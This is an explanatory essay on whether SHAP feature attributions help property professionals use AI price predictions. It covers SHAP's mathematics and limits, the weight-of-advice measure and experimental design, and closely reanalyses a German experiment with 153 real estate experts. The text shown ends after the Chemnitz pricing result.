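# Do SHAP Explanations Help Professionals Use AI Price Predictions?

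## SHAP values, price models and how use of advice is measured

An automated valuation model is a computer program that estimates the price of a property from recorded features such as floor area, location and condition. Tax authorities, mortgage lenders and city planners use such models when they need values for thousands of homes at once. Older models are linear regressions, which add a fixed amount for each feature, so anyone can look up how much a balcony adds to the price. Newer ones include neural networks and random forests, which average the output of many decision trees. These let the effect of one feature depend on the others, so a lift can add more to the price of a flat on the fifth floor than to one on the first. The model therefore has no single figure for the lift, and its user gets a black-box prediction, a price without any account of how the inputs produced it.

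In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which has become one of the most popular methods for explaining predictions in machine learning. For each prediction, SHAP gives every input a number for its contribution. Researchers call this a feature attribution. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because it works on a finished model and leaves that model unchanged. For a price model, the numbers are in euros and add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

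Companies attach SHAP values to price predictions because they assume experts will make better use of a prediction if they can see why the model made it. Testing this assumption requires a clear definition of SHAP values and of "better use".

### Why valuers get SHAP values

SHAP is usually recommended in property valuation because the more accurate price models are harder to interpret. In *Explainable AI-based mass appraisal*, Kim and Lee (2025) applied SHAP to a regression and a random forest for Korean homes. They describe regression as simple and easy to interpret but poor at capturing complex market dynamics. They say machine learning predicts better, but its opacity is a problem in property taxation and policy planning, where transparency matters most. SHAP is meant to let a tax office use the more accurate model and still explain its predictions.

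*Explainable AI for Urban Real-Estate Prediction* (2026) compares five kinds of model on 1,153 flats advertised in Cagliari, Sardinia. It converts their SHAP values into a "Bonus/Malus" table that shows how many euros to add for features such as a renovated interior, or subtract for drawbacks such as a weak location. The format will be familiar to anyone who values property by starting from similar homes and adjusting the price for each difference. This similarity probably explains much of SHAP's appeal in property valuation.

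The trade-off between accuracy and transparency looks weaker in Cagliari than in the usual argument, though, because the opaque neural network had the lowest average error but only marginally beat plain linear regression. The study also did not test the tables with working valuers, and it left their practical usability to later validation.

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a global professional body, has applied since 9 March 2026. It requires surveyors, including valuers, to decide whether an AI output that materially affects their service is reliable. They must record the decision and any concerns in writing, and a named surveyor must accept responsibility for the output's use. For high-volume automated output, random checks are enough. The section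 on explainability requires firms to describe, on request, the type of system, its basic workings and limits, and how they checked it, but does not require feature attributions. A firm that shows its surveyors SHAP values therefore assumes that the values help them judge reliability. Others make the same assumption. *Enhancing Property Valuation with Explainable AI and AI-Driven Comparable Ranking* (2026), a session on the October programme of the International Association of Assessing Officers, presented SHAP as a way to make valuation models more transparent.

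### How the calculation works

The mathematics comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. To find one employee's fair share, take every possible group of colleagues, see how much profit rises when the employee joins that group, and average the increases. In a price model the features are the employees and the predicted price is the profit. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

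$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a group of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the predicted price when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in predicted price when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

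For example, a model with two features, balcony and location, might predict 7,000 euros per square metre when neither is known, 7,300 when only the balcony is known, 8,000 when only the location is known and 8,700 when both are known. The features can be added in either order, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order in which the features become known | Balcony adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|
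| Balcony, then location | 7,300 − 7,000 = 300 | 8,700 − 7,300 = 1,400 |
| Location, then balcony | 8,700 − 8,000 = 700 | 8,000 − 7,000 = 1,000 |
| Average: the Shapley value | 500 | 1,200 |

SHAP assigns 500 euros to the balcony and 1,200 to the location, which add up to the 1,700-euro difference between the starting point and the prediction. The balcony and location together add 400 euros more than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits that extra evenly between them.

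Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The values must sum to the model's output. A missing feature must have a value of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every group of other features, its value must not fall. Exact values take a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each added feature. With ten features, there are 512 groups to consider for each one. General-purpose SHAP software therefore uses a sample of the groups.

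A price model also needs a value in every field, so the software fills the fields treated as unknown with values from other flats, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. The 7,000 euros in the example is the average prediction over the background data.

LIME, the other widely used feature attribution method, generates artificial variants of the flat, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest variants the most weight. Its values can differ somewhat from SHAP values for the same flat, but users without a technical background read both in much the same way (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023, *Expl(AI)ned*).

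### What a SHAP value leaves open

The 500 in "balcony: +500" is the average of 300 and 700, and the 700 applies once the model has the location. Even the 700 compares this flat with a mixture of background flats, some of which have balconies. The example therefore does not show that the model would price the same flat 500 euros lower without a balcony, though a valuer will be tempted to read it that way.

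Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that such a reading can get the direction of an effect wrong. In their medical example, a chart for similar patients shows the SHAP value for age rising with age, and a doctor would naturally conclude that the model would assign an older patient a higher risk. But when they change only the patient's age and rerun the model, the predicted risk falls. The other features' SHAP values also shift with age, which a chart for age alone does not show. The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, or is close to additive among similar cases. Additive models such as linear regression are also the ones that least need SHAP to explain them.

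The choice of background data affects SHAP values even in a linear model with independent features. Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value in such a model equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value for this flat and its average in the background data. Suppose the coefficient for a balcony is 600 euros. If half the background flats have balconies, a flat with one gets +300. If 90% have them, the same flat gets +60, and a flat without a balcony gets −540. The model and its predictions are the same in both cases. Only the background flats differ, and a valuer may never learn which ones were used.

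SHAP values can also change from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained models and cases, drawing a fresh sample of 100 background cases each time. For one credit decision, two runs had none of their three most important features in common. Disagreement was widespread, even for predictions made with high confidence. These were classification tasks, such as predicting credit default and diabetes, and I would not assume the same rates for house prices. Chen and colleagues also list methods for tree-based models that involve no random sampling once the background is fixed. Still, anyone showing SHAP values to valuers ought to run the calculation twice.

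Correlated features, which are common in property data, raise a different difficulty. Larger flats, for example, tend to have more rooms. The marginal approach fills in the number of rooms without regard to floor area, so the model ends up pricing 35-square-metre flats with six rooms, which it never saw in training. The conditional approach fills in only room counts that are plausible for the known area, but it also spreads credit to features that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that had no access to body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Researchers summarise the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data". *RelShap* (2026) notes that marginal values can break the dependencies between features,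 while conditional values can add estimation error.

Some critics reject SHAP scores altogether. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models, including a small regression model, for which SHAP scores are misleading. It reports that the scores can credit irrelevant features, overlook relevant ones or rank features in the wrong order. These constructed examples prove that such errors can happen, but give little indication of how often they happen in a model trained on house prices.

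For someone who prices property, the most tempting mistake is to read SHAP values as facts about the market. Günther and colleagues list this among the common misinterpretations of SHAP, and the Cagliari study illustrates the problem with two models trained on the same advertisements. In the random forest, location, renovation and floor area mattered most, and the energy rating was secondary. In the support vector regression, another standard technique, the energy rating and, to a lesser extent, floor area dominated. An owner relying on the second model's explanation might pay for insulation, which the first would rank well below a renovation. The study presents its findings as associations rather than causes, and it uses asking prices, which can differ substantially from sale prices.

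Finally, SHAP values don't show when a prediction is wrong. Lundberg and Lee call the property that the values sum to the model's output "local accuracy", an unfortunate name because it refers to agreement with the model, not with the sale price. Suppose the flat priced at 8,700 euros per square metre is above a nightclub that the data do not record, and sells for 7,500. Its SHAP values are still 500 for the balcony and 1,200 for the location. A valuer who knows the street could find the 1,200 absurd and mark the price down. So the explanation can reveal an error, but only to someone who has the missing knowledge, which is one reason to run these experiments on professionals.

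### Weight of advice

Whether people use a prediction well is a separate matter from whether they understand it. Psychologists who study advice have a standard measure for the first part of the question, how far people move. They ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

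If a valuer first estimates 400,000 euros, sees a model's prediction of 460,000 and settles on 430,000, the valuer has moved 30,000 of the 60,000 euros towards the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the valuer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the valuer adopted its prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that a person's final estimate may be close to the model's prediction because the model persuaded them or because they were near it all along. A first estimate distinguishes the two cases, provided the model has not influenced it. In a pilot, for each apartment in turn, the researchers asked for a first estimate, showed the prediction and asked for a final estimate. People who could see the workings of a simple model began to give first estimates close to predictions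 they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned its coefficients as they went. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected all twelve first estimates before telling participants about the model.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero, and it can be misleading when the two are close. If a valuer starts at 458,000 euros, sees advice of 460,000 and finishes at 462,000, the weight is 2, even though a change of 4,000 euros is trivial on a flat of this price. If the valuer instead finishes at 456,000, moving away from the advice, the absolute values in the formula give a weight of 1, the same as if the valuer had adopted the model's figure exactly. Keeping the signs gives −1, which at least shows the direction of the change.

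Researchers handle this problem in several ways. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left out only the cases in which the first estimate matched the prediction exactly. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports two summaries. One drops cases with small gaps and limits every weight to the range from 0 to 1. The other fits a single weight to all the answers together. Before it is limited to the same range, this single weight is an average of the individual weights in which each counts in proportion to its squared gap. The valuer's weights were 0.5 on a gap of 60,000 and 2 on a gap of 2,000. Their plain average is 1.25, while the single fitted weight is about 0.50.

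Pooling, however, gives large gaps between advice and a person's own opinion the most influence on the average. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people tend to overweight their own opinion and discount advice that is far from it, so these are also the cases in which people resist advice. Two experiments that correct the measure in different ways can therefore report different average weights on advice for the same behaviour, and comparisons between arms of one experiment are safer than comparisons across papers.

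### When more weight is better

It is easy to slip into treating a high weight of advice as a success. Whether it is one depends on who makes the larger errors. Suppose that neither the valuer nor the model errs systematically high or low, and that their errors are unrelated. Write $\sigma_p^2$ for the variance of the person's errors, $\sigma_m^2$ for the variance of the model's, and $w$ for the weight on the model. The final estimate is then $(1-w)$ times the first estimate plus $w$ times the prediction, and the variance of its error is

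$$(1-w)^2\sigma_p^2+w^2\sigma_m^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

With typical errors (standard deviations) of 40,000 euros for the valuer and 30,000 for the model, the best weight on the model's prediction is 1,600 / (1,600 + 900) = 0.64. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 24,000 euros, smaller than either alone. A valuer who moves only 28% of the way toward the model's figure may look stubborn, but has the same typical error as one who adopts it outright, 30,000 euros.

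Small changes in weight make little difference near the best weight. A valuer who always moves halfway towards the model's price has a typical error of 25,000 euros. An explanation that raised the weight from 0.5 to the ideal 0.64 would reduce that error by 1,000 euros, while one that raised it to 1 would increase the error by 5,000. A valuer who is more accurate than the model should move less. If the valuer's typical error is 20,000 euros and the model's is 40,000, the best weight is 0.2.

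In practice, the valuer's and the model's errors are usually related, because both estimates rely on the same listing, which may omit problems such as damp in the cellar. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the best weight on the model's prediction in the original example rises from 0.64 to about 0.77, and the typical error of the combination is about 28,800 euros, barely better than the model alone. At a correlation of 0.75, the best weight is 1 and the valuer's own estimate adds nothing. A valuer therefore improves on the model by contributing knowledge that it lacks.

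The discussion so far concerns a single weight applied to every flat. A good valuer would vary the weight, following the model when it is the better guide and overruling it when it is not. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and average weight of advice cannot detect it. Suppose a valuer first estimates two flats at 400,000 euros each, and the model predicts 460,000 for both. If one sells for 450,000 and the other for 390,000, moving towards the prediction would have improved the estimate only for the first.

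| How the valuer uses the model | Final estimate, flat sold for 450,000 | Final estimate, flat sold for 390,000 | Average weight | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes halfway both times | 430,000 | 430,000 | 0.5 | 30,000 |
| Adopts the good prediction, ignores the bad one | 460,000 | 400,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Ignores the good prediction, adopts the bad one | 400,000 | 460,000 | 0.5 | 60,000 |

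The average weight is the same in every row, but the error varies by a factor of six. An explanation could help the valuer tell the good prediction from the bad one. It could equally make both look more convincing, which would raise the weight without improving the valuer's judgment. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes by recording only how far people move their estimates. They also need the true prices or some other standard of accuracy.

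### Three arms

Studies also need to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it comes with. A full test randomly assigns people to three groups, or arms. The no-aid arm prices without AI support, the prediction-only arm sees just the prediction, and the explained arm sees the same prediction with its explanation. Comparing the prediction-only arm with the no-aid arm shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the explained arm with the prediction-only arm shows the effect of adding the explanation. Bauer and colleagues used this design with 153 experts from the German real estate industry.

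If valuers' average error were 40,000 euros with no aid, 30,000 with a prediction alone and 29,000 with an explained prediction, the prediction would reduce the error by 10,000 euros and the explanation by a further 1,000. A software company that compared only its finished product with unaided valuers would find an improvement of 11,000 euros. It could truthfully advertise this as the benefit of explainable AI, even though 10,000 euros of it came from the prediction.

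Leaving out the no-aid arm matters less if a study tests only explanations, but then the study can't show whether people would have done better without the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a model helped people price ordinary apartments but made them less accurate on one with an unusual layout, for which its prediction was badly off. The no-aid arm also shows how much people learn or forget simply by pricing one apartment after another, which would otherwise look like an effect of the AI.

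The comparison is valid only if the predictions are identical in both aided arms. If the arm with explanations gets a simpler model that also predicts differently, the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice's quality from the effect of its presentation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this by showing the same prediction for each apartment to every participant who had a model, and varying only how the model appeared on the screen.

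The number of participants is the harder constraint. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. If individual results vary equally in every arm, detecting the explanation's 1,000-euro effect in the example therefore takes a hundred times as many people as detecting the prediction's 10,000-euro effect. Researchers can afford large samples of online participants but not of working valuers, and an experiment with a few dozen professionals per arm can easily miss a modest benefit or harm from SHAP values.

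## The German real estate experiment: how SHAP values changed experts' beliefs

A valuer who repeatedly sees "balcony: +500" in an AI's explanations may come to believe that balconies are worth more than they had thought, and may price the next flat accordingly even without the AI. Bauer and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this kind of change. They asked each expert how much individual features add to the price of a flat, gave some of the experts AI help on other flats, and then asked everyone the first set of questions again.

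### The experts and their task

*Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the study's online appendix, reports that Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz invited about 6,000 estate agents, valuation experts and property developers through the Immobilienverband Deutschland (IVD), a large German trade association. About one in forty took part, 153 in all. On average, they had worked in the industry for 13.8 years but rated their experience in pricing flats at only 5.7 out of 10, which may reflect the mix of occupations. They were probably more curious about pricing software than those who ignored the invitation.

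The experts had to estimate the asking price per square metre of real flats that the researchers had collected from a listings website in February 2022. They saw ten features of each flat, seven of which were always the same. All the flats were recent, for example, and had three rooms, a lift and a cellar but no garden. The three features that varied were the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony or terrace, and whether the share of Green party voters in the district was below, at or above the city's average. The share of Green voters presumably stands in for the character of the neighbourhood. The researchers chose these three features partly on the association's advice.

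These features allow twelve combinations, and each expert worked through all of them. Such a narrow task avoids overloading people and makes their beliefs easy to measure. It also removes much of what experts could contribute at work, because the model used the same ten features and nobody could visit the flat or look at photographs.

Experts earned a point for each price estimate within 500 euros of the advertised price. Two weeks later, the ten highest scorers each received 100 euros and a certificate, with ties going to the expert with the smaller total error. Only the total price counted, so an expert who valued the balcony 300 euros too high and the location 300 euros too low lost no points. The prizes therefore rewarded accurate beliefs about single features, the study's main data, only indirectly.

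The model was a random forest trained on 4,975 flats in Germany's seven most important cities. Its R-squared on flats not used in training was 0.72, so its predictions accounted for 72% of the variation in their asking prices. Its errors were still large. Asking prices in the data had a standard deviation of about 3,200 euros per square metre. If prices in the test flats varied as much as the rest, the model's typical error was about 1,700 euros per square metre, more than three times the margin for earning a point.

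In Stage I, each expert saw four flats, each with three sliders, one for each feature that varied. The price started at 9,600 euros, the average for flats with the same fixed features in the seven cities. Each slider started at zero and ran from −2,500 to +2,500 euros in steps of 50. For example, an expert who set Cologne at −800, the balcony at +300 and a high Green share at +200 priced the flat at 9,300 euros. These settings are the expert's prior beliefs. The experts also rated their confidence in them on a five-point scale.

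In Stage II, the experts saw eight new flats and now entered a single price for each. Those in the no-aid arm saw only the features, while those in the prediction-only arm also saw the random forest's price. These experts also read in a note that the AI came from researchers at Goethe University, that it could explain over 70% of the variation in prices, and that they were not bound by it. Experts in the explained arm saw the same price and note, plus the SHAP value in euros next to each feature that varied. This value averaged about +652 euros for a district with many Green voters and about −613 euros for one with few.

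Stage III repeated Stage I with the same four flats and sliders, and no one received any help. The new slider settings are the posterior beliefs. The researchers gave no feedback between stages, so the experts did not learn during these stages whether the AI priced well.

### How far beliefs moved

Between Stage I and Stage III, beliefs about a feature's contribution changed by an average of 166.4 euros in the no-aid arm, 165.4 in the prediction-only arm and 299.1 in the explained arm. These are absolute changes, so increases and decreases do not cancel out. Bauer and colleagues found that the change in the explained arm differed significantly from the change in each of the other arms. Prior beliefs did not differ significantly between the arms.

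The figure for the no-aid arm shows how much guesswork such answers involve. Between their first and second answers, these experts learned only that eight more flats existed, but their answers still changed by more than three steps of the slider. SHAP values increased this change by about 134 euros. With statistical controls, the estimate is 135 euros (standard error 41), so effects from roughly 55 to 215 euros are compatible with the data.

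Predictions without SHAP values had no measurable effect on experts' beliefs, although they contained much of the same information. The eight flats in Stage II differed in only three features and always included at least two pairs that were identical except for the balcony. By comparing the predictions within a pair, an expert could have estimated how much the balcony affected the predicted price, which the SHAP values showed directly. Evidently few experts made this comparison, or few changed their beliefs because of it.

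### What the beliefs moved towards

A larger change could still be a change in any direction. Confusing numbers might simply have made the experts answer more erratically. To find out whether beliefs moved towards the SHAP values, Bauer and colleagues started from a standard rule of belief updating, in which a posterior belief is a weighted average of the prior belief and the new information:

$$\text{posterior}=a\cdot\text{prior}+(1-a)\cdot\text{explanation}$$

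Here $1-a$ is the weight of advice, applied to a belief about one feature instead of a price. The researchers then estimated the weights with a regression on all 1,836 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs, twelve from each expert:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{posterior}={}&\beta_1\,\text{prior}+\beta_2(\text{AI}\times\text{prior})+\beta_3(\text{Expl}\times\text{prior})\\&+\beta_4\,\text{SHAP}+\beta_5(\text{AI}\times\text{SHAP})+\beta_6(\text{Expl}\times\text{SHAP})+\text{controls}\end{aligned}$$

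SHAP is the feature's average SHAP value across the flats the expert saw in Stage II. AI equals 1 for every expert who saw predictions, and Expl equals 1 only for those who also saw SHAP values. For experts who saw both, the weight on the prior belief is therefore the sum of the first three coefficients, 0.782 − 0.027 − 0.240 = 0.515, and the weight on the SHAP value is the sum of the last three, 0.033 + 0.083 + 0.249 = 0.365.

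An expert might start out believing that a high share of Green voters adds 100 euros per square metre, while the average SHAP value for such districts is +652. Using the weights for the group that saw SHAP explanations, the expert's updated belief would be 0.515 × 100 + 0.365 × 652, or about 289 euros per square metre.

| Arm | Weight on prior belief | Weight on SHAP value | Posterior belief in the example |
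|---|---|---|---|
| No-aid | 0.782 | 0.033 | 100 euros |
| Prediction-only | 0.755 | 0.116 | 151 euros |
| Explained | 0.515 | 0.365 | 289 euros |

The example leaves out the regression's controls, which include a separate baseline for each expert and each flat, the total price the expert entered in Stage III, and the average prediction the expert saw. It therefore illustrates the weights but does not forecast what a particular expert would enter.

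The no-aid arm serves as a check because its experts never saw a SHAP value. As expected, their weight on SHAP values is close to zero. Their weight on the prior belief is below 1, although they had no reason to change their minds. Guesswork in the first answers would have this effect, and for the same reason the weights in each row need not add up to 1. Experts in the prediction-only arm did not see SHAP values either, but their weight on them is slightly above zero. The increase over the no-aid arm is 0.083 with a standard error of 0.050, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people who see high predictions may raise all their beliefs a little.

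The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the explanation. The weight on the experts' prior beliefs fell by 0.24 and the weight on the SHAP values rose by 0.25, so about a quarter of the weight moved from one to the other. Without separate levels for experts and flats, the two shifts were 0.28 and 0.27, so the result does not depend much on including them.

A quarter is a lot for people with almost 14 years of experience in real estate, especially after only eight flats and when their only evidence that the AI was right was a sentence in the instructions. But the experts rated themselves only moderately experienced in pricing, and they couldn't use most of the knowledge they would normally apply. Valuers who work in one city every day might change their beliefs about it less.

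### Which SHAP values the experts accepted

Bauer and colleagues expected confirmation bias and looked for it in the 708 beliefs of the group that saw SHAP explanations, a count which implies 59 experts. They treated a SHAP value as confirming a prior belief if the two had the same sign. If an expert thinks a balcony adds 300 euros, a SHAP value of +500 confirms that belief and one of −100 contradicts it.

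By this definition, the SHAP values confirmed 49.6% of the prior beliefs, about what would be expected by chance. This low agreement may come partly from the measure, and not only from errors by the experts or the model. A slider left at zero has no sign, so it can never be counted as agreement. The slider value and the SHAP value are also both deviations from an average, so whether Cologne counts as a plus or a minus depends on which flats are included in that average.

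The experts put a weight of 0.303 on SHAP values that contradicted their beliefs and 0.469 on those that agreed with them, about 50% more. The researchers also split the beliefs by confidence, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as high. For low-confidence beliefs, the extra weight on agreeing values was 0.107, which is not statistically significant. For high-confidence beliefs, the experts put a weight of 0.145 on contradicting values and 0.446 on agreeing ones, about three times as much and a difference of 0.301.

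These figures are weaker evidence of a contrast between confident and tentative beliefs than they appear. One effect is significant and the other is not, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The gap between them is 0.194, with a standard error of about 0.12 if the two groups are treated as independent, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

The definition of agreement is also loose, because it only requires the signs to match. Suppose an expert believes that a high Green share adds 100 euros and sees a SHAP value of +652. The signs match, but the SHAP value is more than six times the expert's estimate, so it hardly confirms the expert's belief. In the appendix, Bauer and colleagues therefore repeat the test with a stricter definition. The SHAP value must be closer to the prior belief than both zero and the nearer end of the slider are. This means it must lie between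 zero and twice the prior belief, or within a narrower range if the prior belief is very large. The table shows the weight on the SHAP value under both definitions.

| Beliefs in the explained arm | Same sign: disagrees | Same sign: agrees | Stricter: disagrees | Stricter: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.303 | 0.469 | 0.397 | 0.274 |
| Low confidence | 0.344 | 0.451 | 0.424 | 0.100 |
| High confidence | 0.145 | 0.446 | 0.249 | 0.480 |

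Under the stricter definition, the overall effect disappears. Experts gave less weight to SHAP values that agreed with their beliefs than to those that disagreed, but the difference is not significant. When their beliefs were tentative, they gave significantly more weight to SHAP values that disagreed with them. Only confident beliefs still show confirmation bias, with a weight of 0.480 on agreeing values and 0.249 on disagreeing ones. Bauer and colleagues describe their main insights as robust to the change of definition. That is fair for confident beliefs, but the headline figure of 50% no longer holds.

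The result probably changed because of cases such as the +100 and +652 above, which count as agreement under the first definition and as disagreement under the second. If experts readily accepted SHAP values that were in the same direction as their prior beliefs but much larger, moving these cases from one group to the other would produce this change. The two regressions may also include different terms. The appendix reports one that lets the weight on the prior belief depend on agreement, and the main results list no such term.

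When a SHAP value is close to the prior belief, as the stricter definition requires, it is hard to tell which of the two an expert relied on. For confident beliefs, agreement raised the weight on the SHAP value from 0.249 to 0.480 but lowered the weight on the prior from 0.748 to 0.406. If an expert believes +600 and sees +700, shifting weight from one number to the other changes the answer by a few dozen euros at most, so cases where the two disagree matter more for large changes of belief.

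The result is most robust for SHAP values that contradicted experts' beliefs, where its direction is the same under both definitions. Confident experts gave these values a weight of 0.145 or 0.249, depending on the definition, about half the 0.344 or 0.424 that unsure experts gave them.

It is less clear whether that is a mistake. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who updated by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their prior belief. This holds if the person knows how reliable the explanation is, but the experts did not know, and they could judge the SHAP values only by comparing them with what they already believed.

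Suppose an expert is 90% sure that balconies raise prices, and thinks the SHAP values are equally likely to be informative, with the correct sign, or noise, with a random sign. A positive SHAP value for a balcony would raise the probability that the values are informative from 50% to 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%. A negative one would lower it to 0.05 / 0.30, or 17%. If the expert were only 60% sure about balconies, these probabilities would be 55% and 44%. A perfectly rational expert would therefore trust explanations more when they matched the expert's beliefs, and the gap would be much wider for confident beliefs, which is the pattern in the first version of the test.

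The behaviour still fits the usual description of confirmation bias, which is giving more weight to information that agrees with one's beliefs. It does harm when a confident belief is wrong and the SHAP value is right, but it protects the expert when the belief is sound and the SHAP value is an artefact of correlated features or of the background data. The experiment has no independent measure of what a balcony in Cologne is worth, so its results cannot show which case applies.

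*Please Take Over*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports a related pattern among real estate agents who could delegate the valuation of a flat to an AI. Agents with little knowledge of the field delegated more to an AI with explanations only when the explanations matched their preconceptions. Those with extensive knowledge were generally more willing to delegate once they had an explanation. In the German experiment, the confident participants were the selective ones. Both results can hold because agents who know little can still be confident.

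### Learning or copying

By Stage III, each expert in the explained arm had seen 24 SHAP values, all in euros and all for the same three features. They then had to enter a figure in euros for each of those features. Experts in the other arms had seen no such figures. An expert who remembered the SHAP values from a few minutes earlier could have set the slider near them without changing their mind about the housing market. Even an expert who tried to answer afresh might have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have recently seen, whether or not it is informative.

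The contest gave experts another reason to copy the AI. Those who suspected that it priced better than they did could enter its figures to try to win a prize, whatever they privately believed. The researchers also hinted fairly plainly at the answer they were looking for by asking the same question twice and showing numbers in between.

The three arms show that the change came from the SHAP values and not from the predictions, but they cannot show how much of it was anchoring. Measuring anchoring would have required a fourth arm in which participants saw euro figures from another source, such as a colleague's guesses or a random draw. The experiment also had no delay between Stages II and III, apart from a short questionnaire about the AI.

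The experts did not all copy the SHAP values. If they had, the weight on the SHAP value would have been near 1, but it was 0.365. That average could still arise if about a third of the experts copied the values completely and the rest ignored them. The published averages do not distinguish this from a moderate change in every expert's beliefs.

The role of confidence is somewhat better evidence. Experts who merely repeated remembered numbers would have no reason to treat a contradicting number differently when their prior belief was firm, so the experts evidently compared the SHAP values with their own views before using them. The role of confidence is weaker evidence against anchoring, because people who are sure of an answer may be less open to any outside number, whether or not it is part of an explanation.

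The strongest evidence that experts did more than copy remembered figures is that the change carried over to a task without sliders. Experts who had seen SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne also gave more weight to the share of Green voters when they priced a whole flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city for which they had seen no SHAP values. Bauer and colleagues found this mainly among experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. However, the experts priced the flat only minutes later in the same session, and a number fresh in the mind can affect a whole price as well as a slider setting. Explanations also altered later decisions in the companion lending game, where players never entered a figure for any feature, so copying is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

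The experts also distributed 100 stars among the three features according to their importance, once after Stage I and again after Stage III. A shift in the stars towards the features with the largest SHAP values would have been good evidence of learning, because an expert cannot copy a SHAP value in euros directly into a number of stars. Neither the paper nor the appendix reports the results.

Even with a perfect model, copying the SHAP values would also have been a poor way to set the sliders, because the two used different baselines. The sliders measured contributions from 9,600 euros, the average for flats with the seven fixed features. SHAP values start from the model's average prediction over its background data, which the appendix does not describe. If the researchers used their full data set, that average was about 7,200 euros, and about 60% of the flats behind it had a balcony. The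 share is probably higher among recent three-room flats with a lift. If so, the 9,600 euros already include most of a balcony's value, and an expert who understood the explanation would have set the slider below the SHAP value. This may be one legitimate reason for a weight below 1, but the instructions gave the experts little help in seeing it.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers removed the sliders and found no learning. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) recruited 149 German real estate agents to price four flats described by eight features. As in the earlier experiment, a randomly chosen group saw explanations and the rest did not. But these explanations came before the task and consisted of one SHAP plot per feature, showing how the predicted price varied with that feature, and SHAP values for three example flats. For each flat, the agents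 then chose whether their own price or the AI's should count, and entered their own price either way.

The explanations changed neither how the agents weighed the features in their own prices nor what they believed about the AI's weighting. For flats that agents had chosen to price themselves before seeing any description, the two groups' average errors differed by about 700 euros, a tiny difference given that errors on whole flats ran to hundreds of thousands. The explanations did lower the agents' confidence. Those who had seen the plots expected to get 44% of their prices right, against 54% in the other group.

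This is weaker evidence against learning than it may seem, because the agents saw the plots only once, for eight features, whereas the earlier experts saw three numbers beside three features on eight flats in a row. With only four prices per agent, the researchers could also have missed a modest shift in the weights. Experts may need to see a few simple numbers repeatedly before their beliefs change, or part of the earlier change may have been copying. Both explanations fit the two results equally well. An experiment could test them by waiting a week and then having the experts price pairs of flats that differ only in the balcony.

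## Whether the explanations improved decisions: the German experts and a companion lending game

New beliefs about Green voters help a company only if they lead its experts to set better prices. Bauer and colleagues report one result on prices, from the last task of their experiment.

### The flat in Chemnitz

The experts priced the flat in Chemnitz without help from the AI. The flat had the same seven fixed features as the earlier flats. The table shows the average estimates in euros per square metre.

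| Arm | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-aid | 4,752 | 5,231 | +479 |
| Prediction-only | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Explained | 3,140 | 6,092 | +2,952 |

Experts who had seen SHAP values priced the flat much lower in a district with few Green voters and much higher in one with many. The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had shown effects in the same directions. In the district with few Green voters, these experts' prices differed from those in each of the other arms at the 5% significance level, but in the district with many, they differed only at the 10% level, which most researchers treat as weak evidence.

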